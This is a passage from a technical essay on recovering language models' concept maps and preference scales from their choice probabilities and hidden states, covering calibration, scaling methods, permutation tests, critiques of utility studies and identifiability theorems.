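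The model may have learned the concept "violin" well and "theorbo" (a kind of large lute) poorly. If logit differences are raw evidence, a difference of 2.2 is less trustworthy for theorbos than for violins, and a method that converts both into the same distance on a map of concepts ignores this.

### Calibration

Engineers usually judge confidence by calibration, meaning how closely stated or implied probabilities match the actual rate of correct answers. Qwen's logit differences were well calibrated on the picture tasks after the researchers divided them by a single fitted number. This calibration helps people decide when to trust an answer, but it is much weaker evidence of what the logit difference represents.

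Suppose that half of the questions in a test are easy and a model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 60% right. If its confidence is 0.9 on every easy question and 0.6 on every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated. Yet among the easy questions, its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it fails the fixed-strength test. Its confidence is also higher on easy mistakes than on hard ones, the reverse of the folded-X. The model has only learned which kinds of question it tends to get right. So although statistical decision confidence implies calibration, a model can be calibrated without having it.

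Calibration also depends on a scale that the researcher can adjust. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had to divide GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 to make its probabilities match its accuracy. The same division would turn the 0.90 on the violin question into 0.63. It would not change the order of the questions from least to most confident, or the direction of either branch of a folded-X.

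Training also affects calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to predict the next token, are well calibrated about the meaning of their sampled answers. Training them to follow instructions breaks this calibration, as does having them reason before answering. Most models that can answer thousands of forced-choice questions have had instruction training, so researchers shouldn't read their raw probabilities as chances of being right.

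### Whether models use their confidence

The logit difference could be a good measure of evidence without affecting what the model does next. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by showing Qwen its own answers to the contrast task and letting it either output or withhold each one. The prompt told it to withhold an answer unless it thought the answer had a 60% chance of being correct.

Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. Of those it kept, 99.95% were correct, compared with 92.2% of all answers. The logit difference predicted these decisions better than the strength of the picture did (AUROC 0.840 against 0.796), and a rule that withheld the answers with the smallest logit differences would have agreed with Qwen on 91.6% of trials. That is a good match, but much of it could arise by chance, since two policies that each withheld 87.7% of answers at random would agree on about 78% of trials.

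The paper calls this behaviour near-optimal, but that is true only of the ordering, because Qwen was good at picking out its safest answers. It was very bad at applying the threshold. The answers it withheld were 91.2% correct, far above the 60% in the instruction.

*Causal Evidence* goes further by changing the confidence itself. It used factual questions with four options, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. In the first phase, each model had to answer, and the researchers recorded its confidence. In the second, it could also abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its first-phase confidence predicted which ones about ten times more strongly than a question's difficulty or topic did. When its confidence was about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

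In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a direction to its hidden states during new questions. To get this direction, they averaged the hidden states from 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, then subtracted the average for 25 questions on which it barely did. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Steering at full strength lowered this to 7.0% in the "confident" direction and raised it to 66.5% in the opposite direction.

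This is a large effect, though the name "confidence" for that direction is open to question. The researchers chose the direction by comparing how much the model favoured answering over abstaining, so pushing along it should make the model answer more, even if it is unrelated to being right. They also report that 67.1% of the effect came from a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26.2% from a change in the rule that links confidence to abstaining. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when "abstain" had the highest probability, which almost guaranteed that the first route would account for a large share.

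The fourth phase is more convincing on this point. The researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence fell below a threshold, and varied that threshold from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase, when it had no option to abstain, predicted its decisions about as strongly as the threshold did. Like Qwen, it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The other three models also relied on their confidence, although the researchers had left out Llama-3.1-70B because it abstained on just 4% of questions in the second phase.

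Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested four models that answered without reasoning. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, while confidence stated in words, on a ten-step scale, reached only 0.53 to 0.65. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer, by 0.05 to 0.26. This favours using the logit difference for a map, since the aim is to measure the evidence rather than the model's willingness to commit.

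### Questions without a right answer

All these tests need a right answer, and the strictest ones also need a single axis along which the researcher can vary the evidence. The question "Is a violin more like a cello or a hammer?" has neither, so a researcher can't hold Δ fixed or collect the model's errors.

In a thought experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, a model has to say which of two items it has seen more often during an experiment, but it can't separate this from how familiar the items are in general. Its hidden variable is then the sum of both kinds of familiarity, plus noise. Because this task has right answers, the researcher would notice the model's confident mistakes about famous items. Now suppose that on the violin question, 1.5 of the 2.2 comes from similarity and 0.7 from how often "violin" and "cello" occur in the same sentence. This question has no right answer, so the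 researcher has no mistakes to notice, and the extra 0.7 makes the two instruments look closer together on the map.

Human answers could serve as the correct ones, with the share of people who choose "cello" as the strength of the evidence. But an "error" would then be a disagreement with people, so a model with well-organised concepts that differ from ours would fail the test. Another approach is to compare how well different formulas explain confidence, without using accuracy. Shekhar and colleagues cite a study that did this with people, on a three-option task in which no option was objectively correct. The gap in probability between the two most probable options explained people's confidence better than the probability of the chosen option did.

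A researcher can also test the same model on similarity questions that have a correct answer, such as whether 12 is closer to 9 or to 20. If the model failed, that would be a good reason to distrust its logit differences about violins. Passing would be weaker evidence that they can be trusted, because Qwen passed the test on contrast but then did not show the folded-X pattern on CLEVR.

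## Building a map from the choices and testing it against chance

Each logit difference or count describes only two or three items. Several formulas can combine thousands of these measurements into a map, but they rest on different assumptions. Some produce a tidy map from any data, so testing the map against chance matters at least as much as building it.

### A single scale

The simplest map is a line. In the Bradley–Terry model, each item x has a value u(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

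P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

The logit difference for each pair is then the difference between its two items' values. With 500 items, 500 values must account for 124,750 pairs, so the model is easy to refute if it is wrong.

Thurstone's model reaches nearly the same curve by another route. Each item's value varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the respondent picks whichever item is higher at that moment:

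P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the probability of choosing the item with the higher mean is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. A difference of 1 under Bradley–Terry gives 0.73. Thurstone's version has the practical advantage of letting σ vary between items, so it can represent a respondent who is erratic about one item and firm about another.

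A line suits questions about more and less, such as which of two outcomes is better. It also works for part of the violin question, because when "violin" is the fixed cue, the other objects can be placed on a line by their distance from it. But a line can't always represent the similarities between every pair of instruments. If violin, trumpet and drum are all equally unlike one another, they should be equally far apart on the map, which is impossible for three separate points on a line.

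### Distances between many items

For a map with more dimensions, researchers can start from the rule, usually named after Shepard and Luce, that the first section used for two options. With cue i and any number of options, the probability of choosing j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)) / Σ exp(−d(i,k)),

where the sum runs over the options. If the cue is itself an option, as when the respondent has to identify which item it has just seen, the answers in both directions give the distance:

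d(i,j) = −½ ln[ p(j|i) p(i|j) / (p(i|i) p(j|j)) ].

Another approach ignores how often the respondent picks one item for the other and compares their whole patterns of answers. Schiekiera and colleagues' questions, for example, produce a table with one row per cue and one column per response. "Violin" and "viola" may have similar rows because both lead to "bow" and "orchestra". The usual measure is the cosine,

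cos(a,b) = Σ a(k) b(k) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two rows have the same proportions and 0 when they share no responses. In that study each row holds only 626 picks spread over 4,999 columns, so two related cues can easily miss each other. And a word that the model picks for almost every cue makes all the rows look alike.

When the researcher has full probability distributions, Hellinger distance is a natural choice:

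H(p,q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(k) q(k))).

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Odd-one-out answers need a different method, since each involves three items. The software gives every object a vector x and takes the similarity of two objects to be the product s(i,j) = x(i)·x(j). The probability that the respondent pairs i with j and rejects k is then

exp(s(i,j)) / [exp(s(i,j)) + exp(s(i,k)) + exp(s(j,k))].

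A fitting algorithm adjusts the items' vectors until the observed answers are as probable as possible. Researchers call the result a triplet embedding. One popular version, SPoSE, keeps all the numbers in the vectors at zero or above and pushes most of them towards zero, which tends to give dimensions that people can name, such as "food-related".

### Four items in a ring

Suppose that a model reads descriptions of the seasons and has to name each one. It gives these probabilities:

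| Description | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Summer | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Winter | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

For spring and summer, the sum in the Hellinger formula is √(0.90 × 0.05) + √(0.05 × 0.90) = 0.424, so the distance is √0.576 = 0.76. Spring and autumn overlap only in the summer and winter columns, so the sum is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and the distance is √0.90 = 0.95. Each season is closer to its neighbours than to its opposite, so the four form a ring.

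Now suppose the model still gives 0.90 to the right season but spreads the other 0.10 evenly, 0.033 to each. Every distance becomes 0.77 and the ring is gone. The model's answers and its confidence in them are exactly the same as before, because the order of the seasons lies entirely in the runner-up probabilities. A researcher who recorded one answer per question at a temperature of 0 would see four correct answers in both cases. With a hundred samples of the spring question at a temperature of 1, "autumn" would turn up about three times if the leftover were even and never if the ring were real. (It would fail to turn up by chance about 3% of the time.)

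Measurements are also most likely to be wrong when probabilities are small. If each season's opposite gets a probability of 0.001 instead of 0, and its neighbours get 0.0495 each, the distance between opposites falls from 0.95 to 0.92. Shepard and Luce's formula is even more sensitive to small probabilities. When opposites get 0, it puts neighbours 2.89 apart and opposites infinitely far apart, because the logarithm of zero has no finite value.

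Multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into positions. The classical version squares the distances, subtracts the mean of each row and column, adds back the overall mean and multiplies by −½. The resulting table has a set of main axes, each with an eigenvalue that measures how far the points spread along it. Non-metric versions try to preserve only the rank order of the distances, which is safer when the researcher doesn't trust the sizes of the distances.

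For the ring of seasons, the classical method gives three axes with eigenvalues of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.13. The first two place the seasons at the corners of a square, and the third places spring and autumn slightly above summer and winter. The first two axes capture 88% of the spread, so the flat square is a fair summary.

For the even version, all three eigenvalues are 0.29 and the seasons sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A tetrahedron looks like a square from certain angles, so a flat plot could show a neat ring, with any season opposite any other, even though the data contain no order.

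### Coherence

Some tests against chance don't require a map. One checks whether the choices are transitive, meaning that whenever x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z. Coin tosses would break this rule in a quarter of all triples on average, since two of the eight possible sets of results form a cycle. A low cycle rate is good evidence that the choices aren't random, but little evidence of conceptual structure, because a model that always picked the more common word would also have no cycles.

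Additivity is a stricter test than transitivity. Suppose the logit difference between x and y is 1.2 and that between y and z is 0.8. On a single scale, the difference between x and z must be 2.0. If the researcher measures 0.3, the order is still transitive, but the differences don't fit a single scale. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.2, the gap of 1.7 is nearly five times its combined standard error, too large for noise to explain plausibly.

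A map of similarities has to pass this test for each cue separately. It also has to pass a version that combines three cues. For example, the logit differences for cello over guitar given "violin", violin over cello given "guitar", and guitar over violin given "cello" must add up to zero, because each of the three distances enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested additivity using amounts of money. They described a traveller or tenant to six models and asked how much the price of one flight, apartment or hotel room would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. They compared the direct answer with the sum of two steps through a third offer. The two disagreed by more than sampling error in 6% of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B and 69% for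 Claude Opus 4.8, with the other models in between. Qwen's low figure probably reflects noisy answers, since its hotel answers also fitted a single scale worst. Few of the disagreements reversed which offer came out ahead, at most 4 of 96 for any model.

When the models instead wrote a dollar value for each item on its own, the difference between two values conflicted with the direct comparison in 42% to 88% of cases. Logit differences might conflict more or less often, but the result is a good reason to check that ratings and comparisons agree before combining them in one map.

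### Prediction, stability and chance

Adding dimensions always improves a map's fit to the answers used to build it, and with enough dimensions the map can reproduce noise. Researchers can only tell how many dimensions are worth keeping by testing the map on answers they held back. Noise in the answers also limits how well any map can predict them, as with the human judgments in the first section.

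Whether a model's answers count as stable across wordings can also depend on the reference point. Rothenfusser and Blando (2025), in *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method*, had GPT-4o-mini place 50 music genres on eight scales such as danceability and tempo, using 47 wordings for each. The positions for a genre lay 0.156 from their average, compared with 0.765 for random points. A model that put every genre in the same place would have scored a perfect 0, so the distance between different genres is a better reference point than random points.

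In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave five models survey questions about values, then reversed the order of the answer options or changed whether the model replied with a number or with words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in people's answers, so a map of national values built from one format would mostly reflect that format.

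Researchers usually use the Mantel test, a permutation test, to check whether a map matches a predicted shape better than chance. They correlate the measured distances with the predicted ones, then shuffle the item names on one map and recompute the correlation thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match at least as well as the true labels. The test shuffles names rather than individual distances because distances that involve the same item are not independent. With 128 objects there are 8,128 distances, and treating them all as independent would make even very weak correlations look significant. The same test can compare a behavioural map with a hidden-state map.

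The test can't produce a significant result for the four seasons. There are 24 ways to assign their names to positions on the ring, and eight of them (four rotations in two directions) leave the ring unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 0.33. With the seven weekdays, it can fall to 14 in 5,040, or about 0.003.

Mantel's test can show that the order of the names matters, but not why. An unsure model might tend to choose the next letter in a list, such as C instead of B. If so, listing the seasons in calendar order would be enough to produce an orderly map. Running the whole procedure on arbitrary concepts, such as "gravel", "invoice", "Tuesday" and "elbow", would expose the problem, because their map would look just as orderly.

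### Tversky's objection

All these methods assume that similarity behaves like distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that it often doesn't. Distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so no detour can be shorter than the direct route. In Tversky's counterexample, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to the Soviet Union because both were communist, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union are not similar at all.

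He proposed counting features instead. If A and B are the feature sets of a and b, and f measures how much a set of features matters, then

s(a,b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A without B) − β f(B without A).

When α is larger than β, the first item's distinctive features count more against similarity than the second item's. People know more about China than about North Korea, so they judge the two to be less similar when China comes first.

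The set of options can also affect which one people choose. Tversky asked people which country was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Under Shepard and Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options can't depend on the third.

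The formulas used to map a model's concepts hide these violations. Cosine similarity and Hellinger distance are symmetric by definition. Hellinger distance also obeys the triangle inequality whatever the data, so a Hellinger map that obeys it is not evidence that the model's choices do. Two-option choices fix only the differences between distances, so a large enough constant can be added to every distance to satisfy the inequality. Distances of 1, 1 and 3 violate it, for example, but adding 1 to each gives 2, 2 and 4, which do not. The researcher therefore has to look for asymmetry and context effects in the raw choices before building the map, for instance with the three-cue sum described above.

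*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a large set of human odd-one-out judgments and made deliberate use of context. People may group a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine. Showing each pair with many different third objects averages over these contexts. The resulting map therefore depends on the list of objects, and adding a hundred drinks could change milk's position.

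### A map of 1,854 objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the triplet method to two models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 short descriptions of the three objects in each triplet and gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 photographs of them. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets that people had already judged, about 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible.

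The researchers ran the model at a temperature of 0.01 and recorded only the object it chose, so a single answer didn't show how confident it was. The map's finer distances came from trials in which the same two objects appeared with different third objects. SPoSE's predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions, and the researchers kept 66 to match an existing human map.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
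|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Ceiling, from repeated questions | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the distance from chance to ceiling | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Correlation with fully measured similarities of 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Du and colleagues report that the maps reached 87%, 86% and 95% of their ceilings. Guessing alone would reach 51% of ChatGPT's ceiling, so the third row, which subtracts the 33.3% expected from chance, is a fairer summary. The ceilings are also odd, because a model at a temperature of 0.01 should give nearly the same answer every time, and 65% looks low for that. If the true ceiling is higher, the map reached a smaller share of it than reported.

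Even so, the map is compact. The strongest evidence is probably a test on categories that played no part in the fitting. On ChatGPT's map, a simple classifier that assigned each object to the nearest of 18 category centres was right for 83% of 1,112 objects, compared with about 10% by chance. The researchers could also name most of the dimensions. This is weaker evidence because people are good at finding names for things, but dimensions fitted to random features as a control made no sense.

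Du and colleagues fitted each map 20 times from different random starts, and 37 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions recurred with a correlation above 0.90. This tests whether the fitting is stable, but not whether the map depends on how the questions were worded. They used a standard wording for each model and judged that the effect of other wordings would be negligible, which is a strong assumption given what Khan and colleagues found with surveys. Evidence from hidden states gives this assumption some support. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70B identify objects from the same collection by their definitions, after a varying number of worked examples. The hidden-state map from one example correlated at 0.80 with the map from 120 examples, and the map from 24 examples correlated with it at 0.97.

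### A map of preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a single scale to a more contentious subject, the preferences of language models. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which the model would prefer. For most experiments they sampled each question ten times at temperature 1, in both orders, and fitted Thurstone's model to the results.

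In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. The fitted values, or utilities, also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

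They also used the scale to work out exchange rates. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a given country, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to the utility of N units, then looked for quantities of different goods with equal utility. GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. The low cycle rate doesn't support these exchange rates, because they depend on the distances between outcomes and the cycle rate concerns only their order.

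Critics first objected that the order of the options affected the model's choices. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues replied that this is how a model expresses indifference when the task has no such option. GPT-4o consistently chose the money when it was $10,000 and the car when the money was $1,000, and averaging over both orders made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices. These examples suggest that the preference is real, but they don't show that answering "A" expresses anything, since a constant bias like the one in the fox example would produce the same answers. Both readings put the car near $3,000, so the difference between them hardly affects the map.

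A more serious objection is that forcing a choice may create the preference. Khan and colleagues report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when indifference is an allowed answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the models did so for between 48% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences. Defenders of forced choice can answer that Thurstone's model already treats an even split as indifference, and that a language model trained to avoid taking sides may choose "depends" while still favouring one outcome. I think this answer works for the order of the outcomes but less well for their spacing, because nobody knows how much a reluctant choice should count.

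The strongest evidence against stability comes from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models. Four versions placed the choice inside a writing task (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script), and a fifth had no writing task. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

The overall order barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But the outcomes ranged from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so any two sensible rankings will correlate highly. Among the outcomes about human lives, the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across models and fell to 0.42 for Qwen3. About 61% of all outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

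The distances changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. This figure overstates the typical change because it compares the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates. The average factor between two contexts was 1.55. Both figures describe ratios of utilities, which are not the same as Mazeika and colleagues' numbers of lives. Still, even a factor of 1.55 is far too large a change for a scale that is supposed to belong to the model.

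Mazeika and colleagues had tested whether the utilities stayed stable when they translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the labels or placed the choice inside software logs. The utilities remained largely stable, including when compared with a baseline of random values. Trhlik and colleagues explain this by arguing that none of these changes altered what the model was doing. In a related experiment on rankings of countries, changing the writing task made a significant difference in 37% of tests on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature, the rate expected by chance alone.

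Ford and colleagues point out that people's valuations also depend on how a question is framed, so a fair test would compare the models' inconsistency with people's on the same items. Without that comparison, the order of broad categories looks like a stable property of these models, but the distances hold only for the context in which they were measured.

It is also unclear how well the scale applies outside the questionnaire. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes the stated preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured from the choices a model makes when it believes they are real, and cites work by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in the latter. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when a higher-utility outcome is at stake, and found no effect in 8,400 blind comparisons of quality. The higher- and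 lower-utility outcomes were on average 2.18 apart on the fitted scale. With standard deviations of 1, Thurstone's formula predicts that a model asked to choose between two outcomes that far apart would pick the higher-utility one 94% of the time.

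## What output probabilities can settle about the inside

A map of choices describes a model's behaviour. Before comparing it with hidden states, it helps to know how much the outputs could reveal about those states. For the last layer, there is a fairly complete mathematical answer: without further assumptions, even exact knowledge of every output probability determines the hidden states only up to a transformation that can change which concepts are neighbours.

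### The last step

Write f(x) for the final hidden state after a prompt x. The matrix that turns it into logits contains one vector g(y) for each token y, and the logit is their dot product,

z(y) = f(x)·g(y),

which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. If f(x) is (1, 0) and the vector for "cello" is (2, 1), the logit of "cello" is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2.

With lettered options, the logit difference is f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)), which depends only on where the hidden state f(x) lies along a single direction. Even if the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, a million such questions measure only that one direction. If the model answers with words instead, each extra option adds at most one direction. Even the full vocabulary may not help much. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) estimates that the part of the hidden state the last step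 can read has fewer than 20 effective dimensions on constrained prompts.

### Linear identifiability

Suppose that two models give every token the same probability after every prompt, and that their hidden states have the same width. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, under one condition, their final states must satisfy

f(x) = A f′(x),

with the same invertible matrix A for every prompt. Such a matrix can rotate, stretch or shear the space, but can't bend it or flatten it.

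The proof is short. Equal probabilities mean equal logit differences, so for any token y and a fixed reference token y₀,

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

If each state has m numbers, we pick m tokens whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. The m equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) = A f′(x), and A is the same for every prompt because neither L nor L′ depends on x.

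The proof requires the diversity condition, under which the final hidden states span the whole space and so do the differences between token vectors. This is plausible for language models, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The condition fails if, for example, the third number in every token vector is zero, because the third number in the hidden state could then be anything without affecting the output. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to such models and to pairs of models with different widths. In these cases, identical outputs determine, up to a linear map, only the part of the hidden state that affects the logits.

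A small example shows how much A can change the states without changing the output probabilities. Suppose three prompts, about a violin, a cello and a hammer, end in the states in the middle column below. The matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] adds the second number of each state to its first. The output probabilities stay the same if we also subtract the first number of each token vector from its second.

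| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violin state | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cello state | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Hammer state | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Vector of one token | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| That token's logit for violin, cello, hammer | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Cosine, violin and cello | 0 | 0.71 |
| Cosine, violin and hammer | 0.71 | 0 |

Every logit is unchanged, but the violin started out closer to the hammer and is now closer to the cello, by both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.

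*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) therefore recommends relying on properties that every invertible linear map preserves. These maps keep straight lines straight and midpoints in the middle. Groups of states that can be separated by a flat boundary remain separable by one, and convex regions stay convex. So at this layer, there is a definite answer to whether a concept occupies a convex region, as Gärdenfors requires, but the distances in Shepard's theory have no definite values.

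*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation at least as wide as the number of items. With 128 objects and 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can turn almost any arrangement into any other, so the measure would score a model's hidden states and random vectors as a perfect match.

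### Normalisation narrows the freedom

Nearly all current language models rescale the last vector to a fixed length before computing the logits. A shear changes the lengths of most vectors, so it would break this rule. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that the rescaled vectors lie on a sphere, which the last matrix stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse of possible logits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows that the only remaining ambiguity is then a rotation or reflection, which preserves every angle.

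In principle, complete logits would determine the angles after all. But many models multiply each number by a learned factor after the rescaling, and the outputs would be the same if this stretch were in the token vectors instead, so the logits determine the angles only for the states before the stretch. Finding the ellipse is also impractical for large models. At a width of 4,096 it has about 8.4 million unknowns, and Finlayson and colleagues report that the fitting time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width makes the fitting take 64 times as long.

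### Nearly identical outputs

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, p′) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p′(y)),

averaged over prompts, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes while no linear map relates their hidden states.

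Their construction permutes the tokens, which can be illustrated with four seasons. In the original model, the token vectors for spring, summer, autumn and winter are at the corners of a square, in that order, each at distance ρ from the centre. The state for each season's description has length 1 and points towards that season's token vector. In a second model, summer and autumn have swapped corners, and the states for their descriptions have moved with them. Spring is opposite autumn in the original model and opposite summer in the second. Linear maps keep opposite points opposite, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

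| ρ | Probability of the right season | KL divergence | Logit of summer minus autumn, for a description of spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.13 | 3 in the original model, −3 in the new one |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 10 in the original model, −10 in the new one |

As the token vectors get longer, the KL divergence between the models shrinks but the difference between their logits grows. This is because KL weights each token by its probability, and the models differ only on tokens with almost no probability. When ρ is 10, the original model would output "summer" for a description of spring about once in 22,000 samples, so repeated sampling would almost certainly miss the difference.

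In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the token vectors from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of states is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001.

They also looked for the effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each network's final state consisted of only two numbers. In one training run, truck images ended up between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a canonical correlation of only 0.55.

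This shows that equally good networks can arrange the same classes differently. However, the KL divergence between the two was about 1.13, so their outputs were not nearly identical. Using two dimensions also makes the problem worse, because classes arranged around a ring have only two neighbours each. A language model has thousands of dimensions, so it can put trucks near cars, ships and horses at once.

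To get a guarantee, the paper replaces KL with a distance based on log probabilities. For each token, it takes the log probability relative to a reference token and divides it by how much that value varies across inputs. It then measures how much the gap between the two models' scaled values varies. The distance, ε, is the largest discrepancy found in these comparisons and in similar ones across tokens for each input. The theorem shows that the dissimilarity of the hidden states, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions.

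For two dimensions, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 pair had an ε of about 1.55. For 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.00012. So the theorem identifies a kind of closeness that constrains a model's internals, but it gives no practical guarantee for a large language model.

Some evidence suggests that larger networks are more alike anyway. Nielsen and colleagues trained twenty small networks at each of several widths to classify points by their angle. As the inner layers widened from 16 to 256 units, the networks became closer on the new distance and their final states became more similar. Those states still had only two dimensions, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

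In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits. They prove that it also limits how dissimilar the models' hidden states can be. To test this in practice, they trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" on pictures of birds. Students trained with KL named the bird correctly 93% of the time, and the teacher did so 91% of the time. But a linear classifier that read attributes such as crest colour from these students' hidden states was right only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and 3% by chance. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, it was right 72% to 75% of the time.

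This resembles the worry about an orderly behavioural map, because the KL students gave good answers without the teacher's readable organisation. The comparison is imperfect, since the students trained on logits also reached a lower KL divergence, and the researchers have not yet tested language models. Still, the result, like the ring of seasons, is a reason to record the logits of unlikely options.

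### One model's own map

All these theorems compare two models. A researcher who has downloaded one model can measure the angles between its final states directly, but the choice of distance measure is still ambiguous. Shearing the states and adjusting the token vectors to compensate would change the angles and distances but not the outputs, so the outputs give no reason to prefer ordinary distance in the model's own coordinates.

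Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two final states should count as close if they produce similar output distributions, as measured by KL divergence. Invertible linear maps do not change this measure. The same geometry also has two kinds of midpoint. Suppose one prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.599, "Berlin" 0.001 and "the" 0.400, and another prompt gives the same numbers with the cities swapped. The straight-line midpoint of the two states gives "the" 0.89 and each city about 0.05, while a plain average of the two distributions gives "the" 0.40 and each city 0.30. The straight-line midpoint favours words that are likely after both prompts, while the average also keeps words that are likely after only one. In an image model, Park and colleagues found that the straight-line midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured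 a picture of a black-and-white dog.

If a researcher measures distances between last-layer hidden states by the KL divergence between their output distributions, the map of hidden states matches the map of outputs by definition, so comparing the two is uninformative. A match is not guaranteed when the researcher uses cosines or examines earlier layers, so the similarity that Wurgaft and colleagues report between geometries derived from activations and from outputs is an empirical finding.

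### What the rank of the logits reveals

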